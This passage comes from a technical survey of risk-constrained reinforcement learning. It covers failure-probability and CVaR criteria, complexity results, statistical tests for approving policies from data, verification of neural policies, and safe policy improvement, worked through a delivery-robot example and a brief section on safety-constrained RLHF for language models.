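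1. It simulates many possible futures and stores those whose return reaches the threshold.
2. From the stored runs, it computes an upper bound u on the lowest failure probability that the agent can achieve. The bound starts at 1 and falls as the search finds more successful runs.
3. It solves a linear program over the stored runs to get a probability for each possible next action, and draws one.
4. After the agent receives a reward r, the threshold b becomes (b − r)/γ, and the allowed failure probability becomes the share that the linear program assigned to the branch the agent is now in.

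If the problem is feasible and the algorithm has enough time to search, the expected return converges to the best achievable value and the failure probability converges to at most δ. If the search stops early, the failure probability is still at most the larger of δ and the value of u after the first search. When u exceeds δ, the algorithm falls back on minimising the risk, much like the rule of Lee and colleagues, but it can also report that it has done so.

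In the experiments, a robot moved through a maze with up to 67,584 states, uncertain of its position and heading. Some cells held tasks that could earn a reward or incur a penalty. The robot had 5 seconds to plan its first step and 0.1 seconds for each later one. Average payoff tended to fall as the researchers tightened the risk bound, with some exceptions on the larger mazes, where the robot had too little time to search. Randomising the policy raised the payoff considerably. In one maze, with an allowed failure probability of 0.41, the randomised policy earned 1,166.8 on average and the deterministic one 645.0. In a smaller maze, with an allowed probability of 0.3, the averages were 695.8 and 107.5. These two comparisons allow failure in about a third of runs, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap would be at the levels of risk that people accept for real robots.

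The guaranteed payoff problem has a simpler structure, because the worst case depends only on which outcomes are possible and not on how probable they are. The example in the 2017 paper is a mining robot that faces one of two types of ore, the first with probability 0.9. Mining the ore pays 100, but with a discount factor of ½, each step of delay halves the payoff. The robot has three options:

- It can drill for the likelier type straight away, which has an expected return of 45 but fails completely if the ore is of the other type.
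- It can use a sensor first and then drill correctly, which always returns 25.
- It can use a safe drill, which works with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing, so that the robot can try again.

If every run must return at least 5, the best policy is to try the safe drill up to twice and then use the sensor. Its expected return is 37 and its worst return is 6.25. The robot's situation after two failures is the same as after one, except that it has less time left. The updated threshold (b − r)/γ is 10 after one failure and 20 after two. Using the sensor immediately guarantees 25, while trying the safe drill once more and then using the sensor guarantees 12.5, so the safe drill is acceptable after one failure but not after two.

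Chatterjee and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They compute in advance the best return that the agent can guarantee from each set of states it might be in, assuming that the worst possible outcome always occurs. While the agent runs, the algorithm allows an action only if its immediate reward plus the discounted return guaranteed afterwards is at least what the agent still needs to reach the threshold. A standard planner then picks among the allowed actions. Every run reaches the threshold, even if the planner's probability estimates are poor, as long as the model includes all the possible outcomes.

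The guarantee lowered the average return by very different amounts across test problems. In a maze, raising the guaranteed return from 0 to 5,150 lowered the average from about 7,137 to 6,161, a loss of 14%. For the mining robot, the average was about 44.7 with no guarantee, around 36 for thresholds from 1 to 12, and 25 above 12.5. Between those drops, raising the threshold had almost no effect on the average, so engineers who plot average return against the threshold before choosing one may find a stronger guarantee with almost no further loss.

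### How hard the problems are

Linear programming finds the policy with the best expected total in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Problems that set a threshold on the total are much harder, and how much harder depends on the details. Of the complexity classes in the table, NP is contained in PP, PP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP. An MDP is acyclic if no run visits the same state twice before it ends.

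| Question | Result | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Does some policy reach b with a given probability, in a fixed number of steps? | NP-hard | Xu and Mannor |
| Does one given policy stay within budget with a given probability, in an acyclic MDP? | PP-complete | Haase and Kiefer |
| Does some policy stay within budget with a given probability, in an acyclic MDP? | PSPACE-complete | Haase and Kiefer |
| Does some policy make the total cost satisfy a combination of inequalities with a given probability, in any MDP? | EXP-complete | Haase and Kiefer |

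The last result relies on the combination of inequalities, and Haase and Kiefer left open whether a single budget is equally hard in MDPs with cycles. The second row is perhaps the most surprising because it involves no search for a policy. Even if the engineers have a finished policy and know every probability exactly, checking whether it meets the criterion can be intractable.

Xu and Mannor prove that deciding whether some policy achieves at least a given return with at least a given probability is NP-hard. They reduce from the NP-complete knapsack problem, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. In their MDP, the agent passes the items one by one. Taking an item of value v and weight w earns v, but the agent survives only with probability 1/2^w and otherwise receives a huge penalty. The probability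 of surviving a whole selection is 1/2 raised to its total weight, so some policy earns at least V with probability at least 1/2^W exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

These results still leave some problems practical to solve. The hardness comes from large numbers written with few digits, and Xu and Mannor's method of adding the total to the state runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the size of the rewards rather than in their number of digits. For example, if a robot has 1,000 states, runs of 100 steps and whole-number rewards between −40 and 10, its total can take about 5,000 values. The enlarged MDP then has about 5 million states, which a computer can handle. Measuring the same rewards in hundredths gives about 500 million. In practice, the main limit is the number of states in the original problem, which is often too large to list even without the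 total.

Discounting causes a different difficulty, because two exact thresholds on discounted sums can together force a sum to equal a given number. When Randour and colleagues showed this, deciding whether a discounted sum can equal a given number was a long-standing open problem. They therefore allow a small margin, and their algorithm returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". It can return "unknown" only if a small shift in the thresholds would allow a definite answer. This version can be solved in exponential time and is NP-hard even with a single threshold.

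### How bad the worst runs are

The criterion limits how often the return is below b, but not how far below. Medium passes at b = 0 and δ = 0.02 because it crashes in only 1% of runs. Its worst 2% of runs are half crashes and half successful deliveries, with an average return of (−40 + 7)/2 = −16.5. If a crash returned −400, that average would be −196.5, but Medium would still pass with the same quantile.

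As with bad states, one way to limit severity is to impose several requirements at once, which Randour and colleagues call a percentile query. Their example is a journey that takes less than one duration in half of all runs and less than a longer one in 95%. For the delivery robot, we could also require a return of at least −20 with probability 0.999, which Medium fails. If all costs are of a single kind and accumulate on the way to a single destination, the problem can still be solved in pseudo-polynomial time with extra thresholds. But however many thresholds we add, losses below the lowest one can be of any size.

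Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes the size of the losses into account. It is the average return over the worst fraction δ of runs, or in terms of quantiles:

CVaR_δ = (1/δ) × ∫₀^δ q_u du

At δ = 0.02, the CVaR is −40 for Short, −16.5 for Medium and 5 for Long. Requiring CVaR_δ ≥ b is stricter than the quantile criterion, q_δ ≥ b. CVaR_δ is the average of the quantile q_u over u from 0 to δ, and q_u never decreases as u grows, so CVaR_δ is at most q_δ.

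The converse is false, as the Medium route shows, so a CVaR limit excludes some policies that fail no more often than δ allows. With b = 0 and δ = 0.02, the best policy under the quantile criterion has a value of 6.77. The best policy under the CVaR limit takes the Medium route in 22% of runs and the Long route in the rest, and has a value of 5.34. It crashes in about 0.2% of runs, a tenth of the rate δ allows.

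A CVaR limit also doesn't directly state how often low returns occur. An insurer setting a premium needs the average size of the bad losses, but a manufacturer that has promised a certain accident rate needs a probability. And CVaR depends on the exact number assigned to each harm. The quantile criterion only requires engineers to decide whether a crash counts as worse than b, while CVaR requires them to decide whether it is worth −40 or −400. Geibel and Wysotzki had the same problem with explosions and chemical yields.

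CVaR also does not rule out rare disasters. Suppose the Long route had a one-in-a-million chance of an accident with a return of −40,000. Its CVaR at δ = 0.02 would fall only from 5 to 3, because CVaR averages the accident's return over the worst 20,000 runs in every million. To exclude such a route, the engineers would need a much smaller δ or a separate limit on the probability of the accident.

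## Showing from data that a policy meets its threshold

So far, we have assumed that the delivery robot's engineers know every crash probability exactly. Usually they have only records of past runs, and a bad policy may have crashed rarely in those runs by chance. They need an approval rule that is rarely wrong, whatever the true probabilities are.

### Safe algorithms and safe policies

Thomas and colleagues put this requirement on the algorithm that proposes policies. With b for the threshold and α for the approval error, an algorithm is safe if

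Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with V^π < b) ≤ α

The probability is taken over the data. A safe algorithm may assume only that the environment is an MDP or a partially observable one, and its bound must hold for any setting of the tuning parameters. An algorithm is called "semi-safe" if it also needs a false but reasonable assumption, such as that an average of many returns is normally distributed.

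Under this definition, a policy is safe if the data show, with confidence 1 − α, that its value is at least b. An unchanged policy can therefore become safe as more data are collected. The Short route has a value of 7.5, which meets a threshold of 6.5, but 20 runs were too few to show this with the required confidence. Several thousand runs were enough.

The definition of a safe algorithm doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are bad, and a test approves 5% of the bad ones and half of the good ones. It then approves 45 bad policies and 50 good ones, so almost half of the approved policies are bad even though α is 0.05. This can happen because α limits bad policies as a share of all attempts, including those that return no policy.

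### Judging a new policy from old runs

Running a new policy to see whether it is safe may be exactly what the engineers want to avoid. Thomas and colleagues estimate its value from runs of older policies instead, using importance sampling. They rescale each return to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a weight:

w = product over all steps t of π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t)

Runs that the new policy would produce more often than the old one get a weight above 1. The expected weighted return then equals the (rescaled) value of the new policy. For example, if the robot used to pick one of its three routes at random with equal probability and the new policy always takes Medium, each Medium run has a weight of 3 and every other run has a weight of 0. If the old policy never took some action that the new one uses, the estimate tends to be too low, which errs on the side of caution.

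Long runs make the estimate unreliable because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions at each step and the new one picks the first with probability 0.9. A 20-step run containing only the first action has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, and the old policy produces such a run about once in a million runs. The estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on runs that the data probably don't include.

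The engineers therefore need a lower confidence bound L, a number computed from the data that exceeds the policy's true value with probability at most α. They approve the policy if L ≥ b. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute L from n weighted returns.

The first is a concentration inequality. It replaces every weighted return above some cutoff c by c, which can only lower the average, and then subtracts two terms:

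L = m − s√(2 ln(2/α)/n) − 7c ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the returns after the cutoff is applied. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute L. The second method is Student's t-test, which subtracts a multiple of s/√n from the ordinary average and treats that average as normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times, with replacement, to estimate how much the average varies.

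Only the concentration inequality is exact, meaning its error rate never exceeds α. The error rates of the other two methods can exceed α for some distributions. In a simulation with a skewed distribution, a target error rate of 5%, and 100,000 trials at each sample size, the concentration inequality produced no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

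An exact guarantee therefore takes more data. Suppose the engineers have runs of the Medium route itself, so that every weight is 1, and want to show that its value of 6.53 is at least 6.5. The bound from the t-test typically reaches 6.5 after about 66,000 runs, and the bound from the concentration inequality after about 207,000.

### One candidate, one test

A bound's error probability α applies to a policy chosen before anyone looked at the data. Suppose an algorithm tests two bad policies on the same data and returns whichever passes. It makes an error if either test is wrong, so its error probability can be as high as 2α. With 20 bad candidates, α = 0.05 and independent errors, it is 64%. A search through thousands of policies will almost certainly find one that looks better on the data than it is.

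Thomas and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data. A fifth of the runs form the search data, which the algorithm can use repeatedly to choose the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the test. It then tests that one candidate once on the other four fifths. Because the test data did not influence the choice, the error probability is α again, however many policies the algorithm considered.

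If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the engineers can keep the old policy or collect more data. A safe algorithm needs this option because returning any policy is wrong when none meets the threshold. *Policy Learning with Abstention*, from 2025, uses a similar split and keeps the existing policy unless the test shows that the new one is better.

With little data, the search tends to pick a candidate that looks excellent on the search data and then fails the test. To counter this, the algorithm considers only blends of the old policy with a new one. In a half-and-half blend, an action that the old policy took with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever the new policy is. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, trying them on held-back parts of the search data.

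When the data is split, the search can't use most of it. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, instead use all the data to compute lower bounds that hold for all candidates at once. They subtract k standard errors from each estimate and choose the policy with the highest result. They set k large enough that, with probability 1 − α, no candidate's estimate is more than k standard errors too high. At α = 0.05, k is 1.64 for one candidate, 1.95 for two independent ones and about 3.3 for a hundred. Similar candidates have similar errors, so they need a smaller k. The method relies on the estimates being approximately normal, so it would be semi-safe in the terms of Thomas and colleagues.

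### Three experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on three problems: crossing a 4 × 4 grid, getting a car with a weak engine out of a valley (the "mountain car" problem), and choosing advertisements for website visitors, with data from a Fortune 20 company. They set the threshold to the estimated value of the initial policy and α to 0.05.

In the mountain car problem, a single search using the concentration inequality never changed the policy with 50 runs. It found an improvement with 900 runs, or with 400 when blending was used. With 5,000 runs, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

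The researchers also repeated the search as new data came in, switching to better policies as they found them. With the bootstrap, this version found improvements after as few as 50 runs. On mountain car, 200 runs gave a normalised return of 0.7 to 0.86 with the t-test or the bootstrap, compared with about 0.6 for a single search. The repeated search did better because later runs came from better policies and gave more information about good ones. The algorithm approved no bad policies in the grid problem (100 trials) or the marketing problem (10 trials), and its error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%.

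The repeated version's guarantee applies to each round separately, so over k rounds the probability of approving at least one bad policy may be as high as kα. The version in the experiments also reused old test data in later rounds, after the data had influenced which policies were run. Because of this, even with the concentration inequality, the guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small compared with the bound's conservatism, and the low error rates are consistent with that.

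### A probability over possible MDPs

The approval error describes how often data from a fixed MDP would mislead the engineers. A Bayesian analysis instead takes the data as given and assigns probabilities to the MDPs that might have produced them. Its counterpart to the safe algorithm is the percentile criterion, which Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, attribute to a 2010 paper by Delage and Mannor. It asks for the policy π with the highest guaranteed value y:

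maximise y over π and y, subject to Pr(V^π(P) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − α

P denotes the unknown transition probabilities, V^π(P) is the value of policy π if P is correct, and the probability is taken over P, given the data and a prior. The best y for a given policy is a quantile of its value across possible MDPs, whereas the quantiles in the previous section were of the return across runs.

Suppose, as before, that the engineers think there is an 80% chance that Short's value is 7.5 and a 20% chance that it is 5. At α = 0.2, the guaranteed value of Short is 7.5. At α = 0.1, it falls to 5, so Medium is the better choice if the engineers are sure that its value is 6.53.

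Delage and Mannor proved that finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard. The usual substitute is a robust MDP. The engineers construct an ambiguity set, a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with probability at least 1 − α, and look for the policy with the highest value under the worst member of the set. The policy's true value is at least this worst-case value whenever the true probabilities are in the set, so the worst-case value is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − α, though it is often lower than necessary.

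Solving a robust MDP is NP-hard in general, but it becomes tractable if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for every state and action. Assuming this makes the result more cautious in two ways. First, each state and action needs its own set, so with 1,000 states and 4 actions each, 95% confidence overall by the union bound leaves each of the 4,000 sets an error probability of only 0.00125%. Second, the worst cases chosen for different states may be unable to occur together. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone that the wind might push into an obstacle on its left or on its right, but is unlikely to push into both.

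A set can be too cautious even in a tiny problem. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an MDP with four states and one action. From the initial state, the agent moves to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The transition probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so their averages are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The required confidence is 80%.

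If q is the probability of the bad state, the value is 0.25 − 1.25q. Under this distribution, q is below 0.077 with probability 0.8, so the best possible guarantee is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077, or about 0.15 (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17). The standard ambiguity set contains all transition probabilities within a total distance of 0.277 from the average. Its worst member gives the bad state a probability of 0.18, which lowers the guarantee to 0.025. The set is so large because it also covers uncertainty about which of the two good states the agent reaches, even though their rewards are equal.

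Behzadian and colleagues reduce this loss by changing the shape of the set. They report that in the same example, with sets constructed slightly differently, the guarantee rises from −0.06 to 0.16 while the volume of the set hardly changes. Lobo and colleagues avoid an explicit set by taking, for each state and action, the α-quantile of the next step's value over samples of the possible transition probabilities. This gives the percentile criterion itself when there is only one real transition, as here, and a lower bound on it in larger problems.

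### Counting failures of a finished policy

When engineers already have a policy and can run it safely, perhaps on a closed site, they don't need weights or a model of the environment. They can count failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, then N runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. To show that p is at most δ, they choose N so that

(1 − δ)^N ≤ α

For δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this gives N = 299. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% completes 299 runs without a failure only 4.95% of the time, and a worse policy does so less often. At 95% confidence, the number of runs needed is roughly 3/δ, so reducing δ tenfold requires about ten times as many runs. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) state the same rule in *SPoRt* for any property that a run either satisfies or violates. The rule is distribution-free, meaning it assumes nothing about how failures arise except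 that the runs are independent and come from the same conditions.

Such a test also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. Allowing a few failures helps, provided that the number of runs grows too. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the exact calculation, in which the upper bound on p is the rate at which k or fewer failures in N runs would have probability α. The policy is acceptable if this bound is at most δ. For δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the tests compare as follows:

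| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Pass rate if p = 0.5% | Pass rate if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

Testing takes many runs when the true failure rate is close to the limit. The Medium route crashes in 1% of runs, so it meets a limit of 2%. The zero-failure test for that limit takes 149 runs, and the route would pass it only 22% of the time. A test of about 1,300 runs that allows up to 17 crashes would raise this to around 90%.

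The engineers must set the terms of the test before they start. If they repeat the 299-run test whenever a policy fails it, a policy with a 1% failure rate has a 9.7% chance of passing within two attempts and a more than 50% chance within 14. Repeating the test on one policy creates the same problem as testing several candidates.

The marketing experiment of Thomas and colleagues had no wrong approvals in ten trials. By the same formula, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

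### Both probabilities in one statement

A successful test supports a statement with two probabilities: "with confidence 1 − α, the failure probability is at most δ". Written out, the test guarantees

Pr over test data(the test approves π, although Pr over runs(π fails) > δ) ≤ α

*CORE-RL* also separates the confidence level of the estimate from the maximum acceptable failure rate for deployment. After 299 runs without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. This doesn't mean the policy has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the policy was to meet it before the test.

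If a policy fails each run with probability p, the probability that it passes all 299 runs and then fails the next one is p(1 − p)²⁹⁹. This is at most about 0.12% for any p, because a policy that fails often is very unlikely to pass all 299 runs. Adding the 5% and the 1% to predict trouble in 6% of cases would therefore greatly overstate the risk.

A third level is useful when the environment itself varies. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a fixed policy on tasks drawn from a distribution and bounds the probability that its performance on the next task is too low. Rickard and colleagues train a policy on sampled environments and guarantee, with confidence 1 − α, that its success probability is below λ in at most a share ε of new environments. For a simulated drone trained on 200 sampled wind conditions, λ was 0.195 and ε was 0.245.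 In tests, the success probability fell below λ in 7.7% of new conditions. A method that took the worst case for every transition separately reached a λ of only 0.065, with no useful bound on ε.

### Verifying a policy without test runs

If the engineers know how the environment behaves, they can in principle compute the failure probability and have no approval error. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) does this for trained neural networks that choose actions probabilistically. From every possible starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps must be at most a given limit.

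Because the method cannot check continuous states one at a time, it groups nearby states. For each group, it computes the lowest and highest probability with which the network picks each action, and it splits the group if this range is too wide. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. The worst-case failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

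Bacci and Parker checked networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. They proved that a controller for a bouncing ball never failed within 20 steps. For a cruise control system over 7 steps, the upper bound on the failure probability ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on how finely and in what shapes the method grouped the states, so a high bound doesn't prove that a policy is dangerous. For an inverted pendulum over 6 steps, the bound was 0.057. These horizons were typically the longest the method could handle within three hours on a desktop computer.

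Testing can handle long runs and large networks, but it only measures an average over starting states. A robot that starts in a narrow doorway once in 1,000 runs and always crashes there would pass the 299-run test with probability 0.74, while a correct model checker would reject it for any limit below 1. However, a model checker's proof covers only the model. Bacci and Parker treat the environment as deterministic, so their bounds do not include risks from gusts or faulty sensors, though they say the model could be extended to some such risks.

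Cloete and colleagues offer a third option, for a policy that differs slightly from one that has already been tested. Suppose the old policy fails with probability at most ε in runs of T steps, and the new one never takes any action with more than c times the old probability. Each step can then make a given failing run at most c times as likely. Adding up all failing runs gives

Pr(new policy fails) ≤ ε × c^T

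This bound holds before anyone runs the new policy, so it can also cover training. It needs no model, but it shares importance sampling's weakness that ratios multiply over steps. In a simulated navigation task, about 10,000 runs gave ε = 0.009 with 99.99999% confidence. With T = 21, the bound reached 0.1 at c = 1.12 and became useless at about c = 1.25. In later tests, the new policies' failure rates stayed below about 0.025 over this whole range. At c = 1.12, the robot reached its goal only 2.1% faster, while the bound was eleven times ε.

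### High-confidence constraints for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the split between search and test to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce replies with high predicted rewards. Chittepu and colleagues train a second model to score each reply for harmfulness. The language model has to keep the average harmfulness score at or below a threshold.

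Their method trains the language model on one set of prompts under a pessimistic version of this limit, to make the model more likely to pass the later test. It then measures the costs of replies to held-out prompts and uses a t-test to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns no solution. A theorem shows that the probability of returning a model whose average cost is above the threshold is at most α. The proof assumes normally distributed estimates, so the method is semi-safe, although Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the costs are bounded.

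In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and α = 0.1, the method returned a model every time, and none exceeded the limit. With no errors in 30 trials, the error rate is at most 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the claimed 10%. A second experiment, with a model of 3 billion parameters, compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has no final test. Both met the three loosest of five cost thresholds. Only the new method met the two strictest, but the researchers ran just one trial for each threshold.

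The guarantee is a value threshold because it covers the average cost, so it does not limit how often the model gives harmful replies. Suppose a reply is harmful if its cost is above 0. If 40% of replies have a cost of 1 and 60% have a cost of −2, the average is −0.8, and the model meets a threshold of 0 even though 40% of its replies are harmful. To limit the share of harmful replies, one could count them with the method for finished policies. If the model gave no harmful replies to 4,000 test prompts, the number used in the second experiment, that share would be at most about 0.075% at 95% confidence.

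Either test would still depend on how harm is judged, and α does not account for errors in the learned cost model. If the cost model assigns low costs to some kind of dangerous reply, testing more prompts will only make the engineers more confident in an incorrect estimate.

### When deployment differs from the data

All guarantees based on data assume that future runs happen under the same conditions as past ones. Thomas and colleagues warn that theirs is only approximate if the environment changes over time, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. Chittepu and colleagues point out that, after release, harmful prompts may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

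If the engineers can limit the size of the change, they can adjust the bound. The theorem of Cloete and colleagues also covers changes in the starting conditions and in the environment. If a language model gives harmful replies to at most 1% of prompts, and no kind of prompt becomes more than five times as common, the new rate is at most 5%. But if a change in the environment can make each transition in a 50-step run up to 1.1 times as likely, the bound grows by a factor of 117. An original limit of 1% then rises above 100% and guarantees nothing.

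More test runs under the same conditions reveal little about other conditions. If the robot completes 299 deliveries on one dry day, the engineers learn a lot about dry days but almost nothing about rain, and they have a sample of one for the variation between days. If they instead test on many randomly chosen days, as in the multi-task approach, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of days than to the number of deliveries. This works only if future days resemble the sampled ones. The data may include nothing like a new warehouse layout or a person trying to make the robot crash.

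## Choosing the reference value: a fixed number, a current policy or the optimum

The tests in the previous section use a given threshold b, but the same policy can pass or fail depending on how b is chosen. The table lists four common references for the value of a policy from the starting state. In it, π_B is the policy now in use, V*_safe is the highest value of any policy that respects a separate safety limit, and ζ and ε are tolerances of zero or more.

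| Reference | Criterion | Who can supply it | Can any policy meet it? | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | V^π ≥ b | anyone with an outside standard, such as a contract | only if b ≤ V* | an absolute level of average return |
| Policy now in use | V^π ≥ V^π_B − ζ | the operator, who has the policy and its records | yes, π_B itself | that the change costs at most ζ on average |
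| Optimum | V^π ≥ V* − ε | someone who can solve the MDP or bound its solution | yes, an optimal policy | that no other policy is much better on average |
| Best safe policy | π respects the limit and V^π ≥ V*_safe − ε | someone who can state the limit and solve the MDP under it | only if some policy respects the limit | that the policy is safe and not needlessly cautious |

A fixed number is the easiest reference to explain. If the delivery company needs an average return of 6 to cover its costs, b is 6, and the Short and Medium routes pass. The threshold stays at 6 whichever routes open or close. However, nobody may know whether any policy can reach the chosen number. At b = 8 every policy fails because V* is 7.5, and an engineer who doesn't know V* cannot tell whether the policies are bad or the threshold is too high.

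### The policy now in use

A company that already runs a policy usually wants to know whether a new one would do worse. The old policy's performance is a convenient reference value because it requires no outside standard and the company can always meet it by keeping the old policy. Thomas and colleagues used this reference in their experiments.

The result is little evidence of safety in any other sense. If the delivery robot currently takes the Long route, whose value is 5, switching to Short passes the criterion as an improvement, even though it raises the crash probability from 0 to 0.05. If the robot currently takes Short, the criterion rejects a switch to Medium, which would cut crashes by four fifths.

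With limited data, engineers are uncertain about the old policy's value as well as the new one's. A cautious test compares the lowest plausible value of the new policy with the highest plausible value of the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which this test rejects a better policy. Both policies pass through the same uncertain state. If that state turns out well, the old policy earns 10 and the new one 11. If it turns out badly, they earn −10 and −9. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. The test would also reject a policy identical to the old one, because it would compare −10 with 10.

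The remedy is to compare both policies under the same transition probabilities P. With Ξ for the set of probabilities that are consistent with the data, the robust baseline regret problem is to find

max over π of min over P in Ξ of [V^π(P) − V^π_B(P)]

The old policy scores 0 here, so the maximum is never negative. If Ξ contains the true probabilities, which it does with confidence 1 − α, the solution is at least as good as the old policy. The best solution may need to randomise. In another example from the same paper, one action gains 1 over the old policy in the first of two possible environments and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Either action alone has a guaranteed improvement of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average improvement of ½ in both environments.

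Petrik and colleagues also bound how far their solution can be from the optimum. The loss is at most the old policy's own loss, and at most

2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × (e* + e_B)

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms, and e* and e_B are the average errors in the model over the states that the optimal and the old policy visit. For γ = 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1, and average errors of 0.001, this comes to about 1.5, on a scale where values run from −20 to 20. Errors in states that neither policy visits don't matter.

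Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst case for a single policy. The practical version assumes that the model has no errors for the actions the old policy takes, which is plausible if the old policy generated the data. The problem can then be solved in polynomial time. In tests on a simulated website and on trading electricity with a battery, this version did best when data were scarce, because it kept to the old policy wherever the model was poor. A policy that only maximised value in the estimated model could be much worse than the old one.

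The assumption fails if the old policy randomises over every action, since the method then treats the whole model as exact. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) raises this objection and proposes a simpler rule, SPIBB. If an action appears fewer than m times in the data for a given state, the new policy copies the old policy's probability of taking that action there, and it can optimise the remaining probabilities.

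Suppose the old policy takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third appears only twice in the data. Under the original rule, which has a proof of safety, the new policy keeps 0.2 on the third action and puts the other 0.8 on whichever of the first two looks better. A variant without such a proof lets the new policy lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it could drop the third action altogether.

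That proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − α over the data, the new policy's value is at least V^π_B − ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/m) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/α)) − (estimated improvement)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible return. Raising m strengthens the guarantee but leaves less room for improvement.

In the main experiment, an agent crossed a 5 × 5 grid in which each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.75. The old policy had a value of 0.4 and the optimum was 0.6. The researchers generated a dataset and trained a policy on it 100,000 times, then averaged the values of the worst 1% of the trained policies. This average measures the effect of bad luck in the data, not in a single crossing. Ordinary learning from the same data improved on the old policy on average, but its worst 1% were far below the old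 policy, sometimes even with large datasets, because it chose actions on the evidence of one or two samples. The variant's worst 1% stayed above the old policy, and the original rule's were slightly lower. A robust MDP method did worse than ordinary learning. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

The experiment is better evidence for SPIBB than the theorem is. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, α = 0.05 and returns of at most 1, setting m = 20 makes the first term of ζ about 128, so the theorem allows a loss of about 128 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require each state-action pair to appear about 33 million times. In the experiment, however, SPIBB produced safe and nearly optimal policies with m = 20 when the dataset was large.

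The losses that a tolerance allows also add up if engineers replace the policy repeatedly and compare each version only with the last. With ζ = 0.1, twelve monthly updates could lower the robot's value by 1.2 even if each one passes its test. Comparing every version with the first policy keeps the total loss within ζ.

### How much data near-optimality takes

Learning theorists often state near-optimality in a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form:

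Pr(V^π ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − α

The probability ranges over the data from which the algorithm learned π. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" to 1 − α.

Showing that V^π ≥ b takes a lower bound on the value of one policy, which runs of that policy can supply. Near-optimality also takes an upper bound on the value of every other policy, including those that nobody has tried. A crude bound is sometimes available for free. No run of the delivery robot can return more than 10, so V* is at most 10, and Medium must be within 3.47 of the optimum. Closer bounds need data on every action that might matter. Laroche and colleagues derive a sufficient amount from a theorem of Petrik and colleagues. If every pair of state and action appears at least

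8V_max² ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/α) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

times, then the best policy in the estimated MDP is within ε of V* with probability 1 − α. For the 5 × 5 grid with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, that is 8.2 million appearances for each of 100 pairs. Far less data may be enough in practice, but this is what the bound requires.

Improving on a simple policy can be much easier than finding an optimal one. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) compares the two goals for one-step decisions, such as whether to send each of k types of patient a reminder. Its algorithms may decline to answer, but their probability of giving a wrong answer must be at most α. An optimal policy has to make the right choice for every type, while an improving policy only has to beat both sending reminders to everyone and sending them to no one, and can leave any doubtful type on the default.

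For both goals, the number of observations needed for each type, with and without the reminder, is at most

8σ² ln(2k/α)/τ²

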